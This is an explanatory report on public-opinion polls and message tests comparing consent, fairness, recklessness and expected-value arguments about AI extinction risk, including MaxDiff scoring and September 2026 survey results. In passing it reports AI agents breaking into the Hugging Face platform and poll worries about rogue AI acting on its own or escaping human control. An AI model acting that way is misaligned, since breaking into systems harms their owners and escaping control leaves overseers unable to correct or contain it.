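# What message tests show about consent, fairness and expected-value arguments on AI extinction risk

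## The competing arguments and how messages are tested

In debates about artificial intelligence, extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI kills all humans. AI researchers and philosophers discussed this possibility for years before it entered ordinary politics. In 2023 scientists and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Researchers outside AI companies worry too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics,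 in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

People who take such figures seriously still disagree about how to argue from them. The 2023 sentence doesn't assign responsibility or give a probability. Anyone who wants to say more has to choose which considerations to emphasize, which researchers call framing. Some campaigners argue that companies are imposing a danger on people who never agreed to it, or that they are doing so unfairly or recklessly. Others multiply the probability of extinction by the enormous stakes. To find out which approach raises more concern or more support for regulation, researchers run message tests, which measure how people respond to prepared persuasive messages.

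### Four framings

A consent framing is a message built on the complaint that companies expose people to a danger without asking them to accept it. A prominent example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, launched on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signers ranged from the Duke of Sussex to Steve Bannon. They want a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Only the second condition concerns consent. The first concerns safety, and the preamble lists lost livelihoods and lost liberties alongside extinction, so we cannot tell from a signature which worry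 moved the signer.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, bases his objection more purely on consent. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," he says in the press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Torres (2026) makes the same complaint throughout *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, which attacks companies that deploy dangerous technology "without the consent of the people".

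The complaint in a fairness framing is that a few people gain while everyone bears the danger. The essay *The perpetual technological cage* says that "the risks will be shared by all humanity while the benefits would be concentrated". It also allows that some risk might be acceptable if superintelligence were to benefit everybody. That concession separates fairness from consent, because sharing out the profits would answer the fairness complaint but not the consent complaint, and a referendum would do the reverse. Politicians tend to combine the two complaints. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, published by his Senate office, Bernie Sanders objects to powerful men shaping the future without "democratic input or oversight", then asks whether the goal is to make "the very rich even richer".

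A recklessness framing accuses companies of knowingly taking dangerous chances or neglecting care. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a post that Fortune (2026) quotes: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He supported the charge that they do so knowingly by reporting that the builders themselves believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly accused governments, in comments to Katie Forster of the news agency AFP, of letting private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

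An expected-value framing is based on the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss, which sometimes includes future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard academic version in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*: "Even a small probability of existential catastrophe could be highly practically significant." His term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic ruin of humanity's prospects.

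### The expected-value calculation

If AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive now, the expected number of deaths, counting only those people, is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million. "Expected" means the average over many imagined repetitions of the gamble; in any single repetition, AI kills either everyone or no one. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) does the same calculation for a one-in-a-million chance and still gets 8,000 deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

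Bostrom's argument needs a much larger number. He supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives if each lasts a century. Now suppose that some policy cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point:

- One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸.
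- 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

So a reduction far too small for anyone to detect is worth 100 million lives in expectation. With only the present population in the sum, the same reduction is worth 80 lives. Practically the whole result comes from people who do not exist yet, and it depends on an assumption that Bostrom states openly, that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person is already on the way. (He borrows support from Derek Parfit, who thought the step from a war that kills 99% of humanity to one that kills 100% much worse than the step from peace to the 99% war, and who expected most people to disagree.)

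Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, doubts that the expected-value argument is a good way to persuade people. He points out that multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes creates problems that decision theorists have never resolved. Bostrom's more speculative estimates of future lives, which include minds running on computers, are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction yields trillions of expected deaths. By that reasoning, even crossing a street would be too risky. Häggström also calls future lives an "impractical detour", since the listener and the listener's family are in danger themselves and there is no need to bring in people a million years away.

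An expected-value calculation must also include the benefits of AI, and someone who rates them highly enough can accept a 1% risk of extinction. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his own limit at 2%, because advanced AI might save humanity from other disasters. Häggström replies that applying a limit to each new model separately does not limit the total risk, since at 2% per release the chance of survival drops below one half at the thirty-fifth release. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might even risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. An audience that learns to reason by expected value may therefore not reach the conclusion the campaigner wanted.

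### Why consent needs no sum, and what it does need

Häggström begins his paper with a taxi driver asking the family in the back whether he should try to jump a drawbridge that has started to lift. Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can refuse without producing a calculation. If the driver had jumped without asking, they would have a grievance even after a safe landing. The grievance would be about who had the right to decide, so counting the passengers' unborn descendants would add nothing to it, and saving more time would not remove it. Häggström contrasts this driver, who asks, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in Häggström's view has asked few or none of the 8 billion people concerned.

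But the grievance disappears if the probability is low enough. Häggström writes that he would not object if the manoeuvre carried a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, since he runs far greater risks whenever he crosses a road. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes the general problem that a duty not to kill does not determine how much risk of killing is permissible. Forbidding only actions that are certain to kill would permit far too much, while forbidding any risk of killing would rule out things that everyone thinks harmless. The consent complaint has the same gap. It doesn't require an exact probability or a total of lives, but the listener must believe that the danger is more than negligible. Someone who thinks AI extinction is science fiction won't believe they have been exposed to any risk, so "they never asked you" will seem to them a complaint about nothing. This is why consent messages usually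 come with an expert warning.

Requiring consent also creates a dilemma. Giving every person on Earth a veto would block all large projects, but without a universal veto some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström concludes that medicine's standard of informed consent does not apply to a whole society, and calls instead for a democratic decision by well-informed voters. The phrase "public buy-in" does not specify what would count as such a decision.

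Older research on risk perception found that people accept imposed risks less readily than risks they choose, which is why many expect consent messages to work, but the evidence is mixed. *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated a classic 1978 study with 75 Americans and 30 activities, from skiing to nuclear power. Each step towards "involuntary" on a seven-point scale was associated with a perceived risk score 10.2 points higher, and the activities' average scores ranged from 17 to 77. The 1978 data had shown almost no such link. Both results are correlations across activities, and neither study tested a persuasive message.

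### One danger, four messages

Suppose four campaigners each write a short message, and the messages differ only in the middle sentence. All four open with "Experts warn of a 1% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone on Earth" and close with "Governments should halt its development".

The consent message:

> Experts warn of a 1% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone on Earth. The companies building it never asked you, or anyone else, whether you accept that chance. Governments should halt its development.

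The fairness message:

> Experts warn of a 1% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone on Earth. A few owners and investors would get the profits, while all of us would face the risk. Governments should halt the development of advanced AI.

The recklessness message:

> Experts warn of a 1% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone on Earth. The companies building it know this, and they are racing ahead with no plan for keeping it under control. Governments should halt its development.

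The expected-value message:

> Experts warn of a 1% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone on Earth. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 80 million expected deaths, and far more if we count the generations who would never be born. Governments should halt the development of advanced AI.

| Message | Named culprit | Numbers | Time horizon | Emotion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The companies | 1% | Now: the asking should already have happened | Indignation at being overruled |
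| Fairness | Owners and investors | 1% | The coming years, when profits arrive | Resentment |
| Recklessness | The companies | 1% | Now: the race is under way | Anger and alarm |
| Expected value | None | 1%, 8 billion, 80 million | This generation and all later ones | Little beyond the fear in the opening line |

Even though the messages share their first and last sentences, they differ in several ways at once. If the recklessness message did better than the expected-value one, researchers could not tell whether that was because it has a villain or because it has no arithmetic. Messages in real campaigns differ far more than these do.

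### What studies measure, and how

"Works better" can mean at least four things. Believed probability is how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. Concern is how much it worries them. Policy support is stated approval of a measure such as mandatory testing, a pause or company liability. Action is what the person then does, such as signing a petition, giving money or writing to a legislator.

Researchers measure how likely people think extinction is separately from which policies they support, because one can change without the other. In the questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents used a slider from 0% to 100% to estimate the likelihood that AI leads to human extinction in the next decade or two. They were also asked whether society should accelerate AI progress, keep its current rate, slow it or pause it indefinitely.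 A respondent could choose 1% on the slider and still favor a pause. Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% chance of disaster from a plane or a drug, while people in an AI laboratory can use the same figure as shorthand for deep uncertainty. Measuring both is especially important for consent messages, because a good one might raise support for a pause without changing how likely people think extinction is. Researchers who recorded only the slider would wrongly conclude that the message had failed.

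Concern also differs from salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues. Someone may be very worried about AI when an interviewer brings it up but never think of it when voting.

Online popularity is a poor substitute for any of these measurements. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's message on resigning from OpenAI in 2024, which Lichtenberg (2026) calls nearly identical in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to timing, mainly that the public was already angry about data centres, and to the tendency of attention to attract more attention. The recklessness framing was available throughout this period.

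Researchers can choose from several study designs. In an opinion poll, they ask a sample of the public what it thinks, usually without trying to persuade anyone. In maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling messages from small sets. Participants in a dial test use a dial or slider to rate a script moment by moment as they listen. For a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different messages, or to none, and compare their later answers. In a before-and-after survey, the same people answer the same questions before and after they encounter an argument. In a focus group, a moderator leads a handful of people through a discussion, and researchers listen for the reasons participants give and the words they use.

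## Opinion polls on extinction, company conduct and public control

Pollsters seldom compare framings, but they do ask what people already think, and each framing relies on its audience holding certain beliefs. A consent message works only if listeners believe the danger is more than negligible, and a recklessness message works only if they accept that the companies know about the danger. By the autumn of 2026 most Americans seemed to believe the danger was more than negligible, although the size of that majority depends heavily on how pollsters worded the question.

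### The polls of September 2026

On 13–15 September, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Together they make up 63%, though the mildest of the three answers was the most common.

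The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported a higher figure, with 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Because the wording includes "could" and "potentially", someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can honestly say yes. Quinnipiac also asked which worries people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 52% chose the humans against 33% for the agents. Some of the 73% were probably thinking of terrorists or governments armed with AI. Such misuse could also end in extinction, but a message about companies losing control of their own systems doesn't describe it.

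CBS News released its own poll on 18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow development but not stop it. Someone can worry that AI will harm people without believing it will kill everyone, so this poll provides little evidence about belief in extinction.

At the end of September the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed about 1,000 registered voters on superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% oppose companies building it and 61% think humans would keep little or no control over it. Neither result is specifically about extinction, since a voter could oppose superintelligence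 because of jobs or because of who would own it.

Far fewer people agree when the question is whether extinction is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026 said that AI would probably drive humanity extinct. The events of the summer may explain some of the gap between 27% and 73%, but most of it probably comes from the difference in wording between "likely" and "could potentially".

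Support for halting development varies just as much. In early September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently. The polling firm Data for Progress put the proposal to more than 1,300 likely voters, and Common Dreams reported 68% in support and 25% opposed. Within the same month, other pollsters found much less enthusiasm:

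| Poll | What respondents could choose | Share for halting |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Support or oppose the bill | 68% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | Pause, since AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options on pace, including slowing down | 30% |

Quinnipiac offered respondents a middle option, slowing down, and 47% chose it. Many people who back a pause in a yes-or-no question would apparently be content with something less. If a researcher credits a message with raising support for a pause from 48% to 53%, the claimed effect is much smaller than the effect of adding a middle option.

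### What had happened just before

September was an unusual month to poll people about AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI, and The Express Tribune presents the Politico results in the context of those calls. Jacob Coxon's resignation post also spread that month. Quinnipiac's release begins with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

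To attribute the high numbers to these warnings and incidents, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before the summer. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from its March poll, on whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% said more harm and 34% more good, which the university calls little changed. That is weak evidence against a sudden rise in fear of extinction, because someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI's effect on daily life.

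In the recklessness framing, Coxon charged that the builders themselves believe AI could kill everyone. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents think AI leaders who give such warnings really believe them, while 26% think the warnings are marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The argument "They know, and they are doing it anyway" makes sense to the half who think the leaders are sincere, but the 26% would hear it as repeating the companies' marketing.

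### The trend since 2023

Two similar poll results from 2023 and 2026 are weak evidence for some observers' claim that public concern about AI extinction has barely moved in years. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults found that 61% thought AI could threaten the future of civilization, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I*. Politico's figure in 2026 was 63%. But the pollsters asked about different things (civilization can collapse while most people survive), and the national total doesn't show changes within groups.

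YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, it barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Concern has risen a great deal among liberals and stayed static among conservatives. The national figure can stay flat or nearly flat even when one political group's views change. If liberals, moderates and conservatives each made up a third of the public and moderates hadn't moved, the national figure would have risen by (19 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 6 points, which differences in wording and sampling could easily obscure.

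Two end points don't show when liberals moved, or why. President Trump has played down the danger, which may have divided opinion along party lines, and some people may have changed how they describe their politics. Opinion can also reverse between the end points. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes polling by Bentley University and Gallup in which the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in one year, after two years of improving attitudes. The Pew Research Center has seen general worry rise over a longer period, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that young adults' concern was still rising.

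The gap between the parties depends on how severe a risk the question asks about. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, a gap of 24 points. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, a gap of 10 points.

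In 2023, researchers had little reason to expect liberals and conservatives to respond differently to a warning about extinction. By 2026 the two groups held different views before seeing any message, so a message that tested equally well with both in 2023 may no longer do so.

### Why an average of 26% misleads

The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran some of the earliest detailed surveys on the subject. In April 2023 it estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, while 70% wanted AI regulated roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. This broad support despite little worry is a reason to be cautious about the theory that campaigners must frighten people before they will back regulation.

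That June the organisation asked a new sample about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and about 59% agreed with it while 26% disagreed. Respondents also estimated the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports an estimated population average of 26%. Yet in the April survey, which offered verbal answers rather than percentages and asked about shorter time horizons, an estimated 66% had called extinction "not at all likely".

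The answers were very skewed, with many low ones and a long tail of high ones, which explains much of the puzzle. If seven people say 2% and three say 82%, the mean is (7 × 2 + 3 × 82) / 10 = 26%, though none of them believes anything close to 26%. Ten people who all say 26% would have the same mean but would be a very different audience for a campaigner. A message that moves the three worried people from 82% to 92% raises the mean by 3 points without changing the views of the other seven. The median, or better still the whole distribution, would show this.

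The mean can also mislead in an expected-value calculation. Applied to the 8 billion people alive now, 26% comes to about 2 billion expected deaths, yet 68% of Americans in the same survey worried at most a little about AI in their daily lives. Most of them gave an estimate below 26%. A small number of very worried people can produce a mean that high while most of the public is neither worried nor expecting a catastrophe.

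Rethink Priorities then asked another new sample whether they agreed with the statement and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* groups the comments of those who disagreed into recurring themes. The most common was that other problems should come first. The researchers warned that people may have been reacting to the statement's particular wording. That seems right, because the statement is about global priorities and so is likely to prompt arguments about rankings. A person could think AI quite capable of killing everyone and still disagree with the statement because they think other problems are more pressing.

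Some framings answer the objection better than others. "They never asked you" doesn't show that AI deserves attention before climate change or poverty. The expected-value argument is about priorities, so in principle it is the proper answer to these objectors, but the survey wasn't designed to test whether it would persuade them. The researchers also did not code the comments of people who agreed, so the study doesn't show what attracted supporters.

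### Substitutes for a question about consent

A national poll that asks Americans outright whether AI companies need their permission to expose them to a risk of extinction is hard to find. The nearest thing is a survey for the Future of Life Institute. It covered 1,004 likely voters, online, on 19–20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. *AI Principles* (2026) lists the totals for each question. Three of the principles resemble a framing:

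- Nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can keep it safe and under control, and the public strongly supports it. 69% agreed, 45% of them strongly, counted as shares of the whole sample.
- Decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life should require democratic support, and companies or governments should not decree them alone. 66% agreed, 40% strongly.
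- Society should share the benefits and prosperity that AI creates broadly. 67% agreed, 41% strongly.

The superintelligence item, like the institute's public statement, combines safety with consent, so a respondent who cares only about safety will agree with it. The item on democratic support isolates consent better, but it is about work and civic life, and few people think of being killed when they read "transforming work". The item on benefits leaves out the other half of the fairness complaint, which is about who bears the danger.

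These three principles had the lowest shares of strong agreement among the thirteen that the survey listed under human control and concentration of power. 69% strongly agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly, and the same share strongly agreed that companies must represent their systems honestly. Taken at face value, voters feel more strongly about control and honesty than about consent or shared gains. But the principles differ in more than the complaint behind them, because respondents give up nothing with an off-switch and might give up a good deal with a prohibition or a democratic decision. Respondents had also just read six pairs of opposing statements about AI, which may have influenced all their later answers.

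In one of those pairs, one statement opposed monopolies and supported widely shared benefits and public guidance of big decisions. The other said that top AI will concentrate because it takes huge amounts of capital and talent. Respondents preferred the statement opposing monopolies by 69% to 16%, with 15% unsure, but the result doesn't show which of its positions they were agreeing to.

A year before its voter survey, Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 adults who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, in a poll for the Future of Life Institute run between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the top choices for superhuman AI were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. Among people who scored low on a quiz about what AI can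 already do, technology companies were the first choice. The overall ranking suggests that people don't want the companies to decide, which fits the consent complaint, but the bodies they preferred are expert ones. Someone who wants scientists to decide on behalf of everybody wants a better guardian, and might be satisfied without ever being asked.

Bryson Gillette also asked people to rate possible reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Potential extinction was a good reason for 66%, and concentration of power in whoever creates the technology was a good reason for 65%. Of these polls, this one comes closest to comparing extinction with something like unfairness, and the two reasons scored about the same, but people rated each reason separately and never had to choose between them. The 23% who called extinction a bad reason presumably thought it far-fetched or were confused by the negative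 wording.

### Whether companies can police themselves

Distrust of companies is easier to find. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 24% had some or a lot. Semafor reports that only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, though that question covers businesses that use AI, including banks and hospitals, as well as the firms that build it.

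Quinnipiac University found 86% in favor of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed. Because the question mentions a slowdown, agreement is stronger evidence of support than it would be otherwise. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 77% agreed that highly autonomous AI needs review before development and independent oversight, beyond industry self-regulation. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to make a series of choices between policies on 10–11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that mandatory safety and security standards won every comparison that included them. Sponsorship by advocacy groups probably doesn't explain these results, since Quinnipiac's figure is at least as high as theirs.

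None of these questions shows that people think the companies are reckless. People can want independent standards for AI for the same reason they want them for elevators, without having an opinion on the manufacturers' character. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 favored a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, but Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found little agreement on who should regulate it.

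### How much risk people would accept

National pollsters rarely ask for the highest probability of extinction people would tolerate. A questionnaire called *Should we build ASI* shows what such a question might look like. In its scenario, experts are confident that they can build superintelligence, with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance that everyone on Earth dies. The experts put the decision to a global vote, and respondents say how they would vote.

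The design can't capture objections about consent, because everyone in the story gets a vote. A person who votes yes might still be angry if a company took the same gamble without a vote. To measure the difference, a researcher would have to offer the same odds twice, once with the vote and once without it. A single pair of odds also can't show the highest risk people would accept. Someone who refuses a 10% risk might accept 1%, or might refuse any risk at all.

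In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38% of adults were very concerned about a threat to human survival, but 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. Even if everyone who wanted to stop was very concerned, at least about 8% of adults were very concerned and chose a milder option. They may be willing to accept some risk, or they may think that slowing down is enough to remove it or that stopping is impossible while China continues.

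The same reasoning supports a weaker conclusion with Politico's numbers. Since 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk and 48% chose a pause, at least 15% saw the risk and did not choose a pause. But 21% chose neither the pause nor continued development, so that entire 15% could have been undecided, and the numbers don't show a tolerance for extinction.

### Worried, but about other things first

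The Argument asked voters to name their two most important issues, and 6% named AI. In the same poll, 27% thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct. But 25% of all voters thought this and left AI out of their top two, so about 2% both expected extinction and named AI.

Among the 27% who thought extinction likely, roughly 7% (2 in 27) put AI in their top two priorities, compared with about 5% (4 in 73) of everyone else. Because of rounding, the two groups may not differ at all. Expecting AI to end humanity had almost no visible connection with treating it as a priority. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, says the danger remains theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. He expects opinion to move quickly if that happens, as it did on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

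Asking voters directly about AI can hide how few of them name it as a priority. In a Fox News poll published on 28 May 2026, the day before The Argument began its interviews, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But when voters had to choose among all the issues in politics, about 1 in 17 mentioned AI.

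People also rate AI as a less likely cause of extinction than some other catastrophes. In 2023 YouGov asked about nine possible causes, and 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons, 67% for world war and 62% for an act of God. In August 2025 it asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three most likely causes. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 55% picked nuclear war and 34% picked climate change. People who answer "somewhat likely" for one danger often do so for several, and a limit of three picks forces them to choose among those dangers.

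This may matter more to a campaigner than the headline figures. A message that raises concern from 73% to 78% could leave the 6% unchanged, and legislators respond to how voters rank issues as well as to what voters say when prompted.

### Agreement and persuasion

Suppose a campaigner reads that 69% of likely voters want superintelligence prohibited until it has scientific and public support, and builds an advertisement around that proposal. The advertisement might change no one's mind if those 69% already favored a prohibition before the survey, since the other 31% were not persuaded by the proposal when surveyed. A complaint that only 40% agree with could change more minds if it reaches people who had never thought about it and would agree once they had. Detecting a change in opinion takes a before-and-after survey or a randomised experiment.

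Agreement also shouldn't be treated as evidence for a particular argument because many respondents probably have a general attitude to AI that they express whatever the question. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, six reasons not to build superhuman AI, including extinction, loss of control, concentrated power and the transformation of human society, all received ratings between 61% and 66%. Such different reasons would be unlikely to rate so similarly if people were judging each one on its merits. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a hatred of AI among many Americans so visceral that it is hard to capture in multiple-choice answers. A respondent who feels that way will agree that the companies never asked for consent, that the rich will take the profits and that the builders are reckless, and may have felt the same before anyone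 mentioned extinction.

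## Tests in which people choose or rate messages

A person who dislikes AI can agree with every complaint a pollster reads out, but a MaxDiff survey doesn't allow that. In each round they must name one message as the most compelling and another as the least, so they end up ranking things they might all have endorsed. A much-quoted MaxDiff test of AI messages comes from the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety, together with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that messages about existential risk came last, and they conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". (They use "existential risk" and "extinction" almost interchangeably, though the first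 is the wider term.)

The ranking is probably sound for the 18 messages they tested. The conclusion about effectiveness needs a further step, which MaxDiff can't supply.

### How picks become a score

The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages as similar in length as they could. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people online across the United States, then weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

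Each respondent went through 15 rounds. In each round the survey displayed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most compelling and the least compelling. That produces a lot of data from a modest sample:

- Each respondent saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, so the average message came up 60 / 18 = 3.3 times per person.
- All respondents together saw 1,063 × 60 = 63,780 messages, or about 3,540 showings of each one.
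- There were 1,063 × 15 = 15,945 rounds, each with one "best" pick and one "worst" pick.

The simplest score is the number of times people picked a message as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it was shown. For example, a message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times in 3,540 showings would score (1,200 − 600) / 3,540 = 0.17. A message picked as best every time it was shown would score 1, and one picked as worst every time would score −1. Zero means that people picked the message as best and worst equally often, and Trippenbach and colleagues interpret it the same way.

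Each message was shown so many times that chance moves its score by only about 0.02 in either direction, or slightly more after allowing for the weighting and for the same people choosing repeatedly. A theme that finishes clearly last therefore probably didn't finish there by chance.

The scores are only relative. Every round adds one best pick and one worst pick, so the two totals are always equal, and the scores of the 18 messages always average about zero. Some messages would score above zero and others below it whether all 18 were brilliant or all 18 were useless.

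The more elaborate scoring methods have the same limitation. Analysts often assume that each message has a hidden strength u, and that the chance of someone picking message A as best out of A, B, C and D is

e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B) + e^u(C) + e^u(D)).

Adding 5 to the strength of every message multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by e⁵. The factor cancels, so the predicted choices don't change. Researchers therefore can't determine the overall level of the strengths from MaxDiff data alone, however much they collect, and a campaigner needs to know that level before calling a message ineffective. Researchers can learn about it by adding a separate question after each round, such as whether any of the four messages would make the respondent sign a petition.

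### What won and what lost

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest scores.

The abstract says that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", and the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a web summary of the study, repeats this. In the body of the paper, however, existential risk ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. In April 2026, the Seismic Foundation told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its potential concerns. The message test can't support that claim, because participants judged which messages were compelling, not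 which dangers worried them.

Theme averages also depend on a few individual sentences. One mental health message described an AI that was a good therapist until it left the speaker unsure what was real. People disliked it enough to lower the average for the whole theme, while the other two messages averaged zero. With three messages per theme, one message that scores −0.30 beside two neutral ones gives the theme an average of −0.10. Trippenbach and colleagues think that the theme matters more than the wording. Their evidence for this is good at the top of the table, where the children messages all did about equally well, but weaker at the bottom, where only three sentences represent all the possible ways of talking about extinction.

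The paper doesn't analyse its results by whether the three existential-risk messages blamed companies or complained that nobody had asked for the public's consent. Besides theme, the messages varied in tactic, and the tactics the paper discusses are stating a risk directly, appealing to consensus or to what other people think, and telling a story. Consent, fairness and recklessness framings are each a complaint that somebody has wronged somebody else. An appeal to consensus could include any of those complaints or none, so a ranking of tactics doesn't show which complaint works.

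The paper attributes the theme's failure to its focus on "diffuse or long-term threats" without immediate personal stakes. If that describes the wording fairly, the messages did not point to an injury the listener has already suffered, as a consent message does. They would also have left out the simplest argument available to anyone who believes the more alarming forecasts, which is that the listener could be dead within ten years.

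Inequality, the theme closest to the fairness framing, did poorly. That may not mean the fairness framing would also do poorly, because a message about AI widening the gap between rich and poor leaves out that everyone else carries a risk of being killed.

### From "least chosen" to "ineffective"

MaxDiff rankings show how messages compare with each other, but not how much any of them changes people's views. Suppose reading a message about jobs raises support for AI regulation by 9 points, and reading one about extinction raises it by 6. If the effects were instead 0.5 and 0.2 points, respondents who could tell which message affected them more would still choose jobs over extinction, and the rankings would look the same. But the extinction message would be very effective only in the first case. Researchers run randomised experiments on extinction warnings because telling these cases apart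 requires a comparison with people who read nothing.

A headline that the public ranks a risk last can be true even when most people are concerned about that risk. *UK Compass*, a report by the research group Diffusion on British attitudes to AI, asked people how concerned they were about fourteen specific risks. Deepfakes ranked highest, with 51% extremely concerned, but even for the lowest-ranked risks, a majority chose one of the top three levels of concern.

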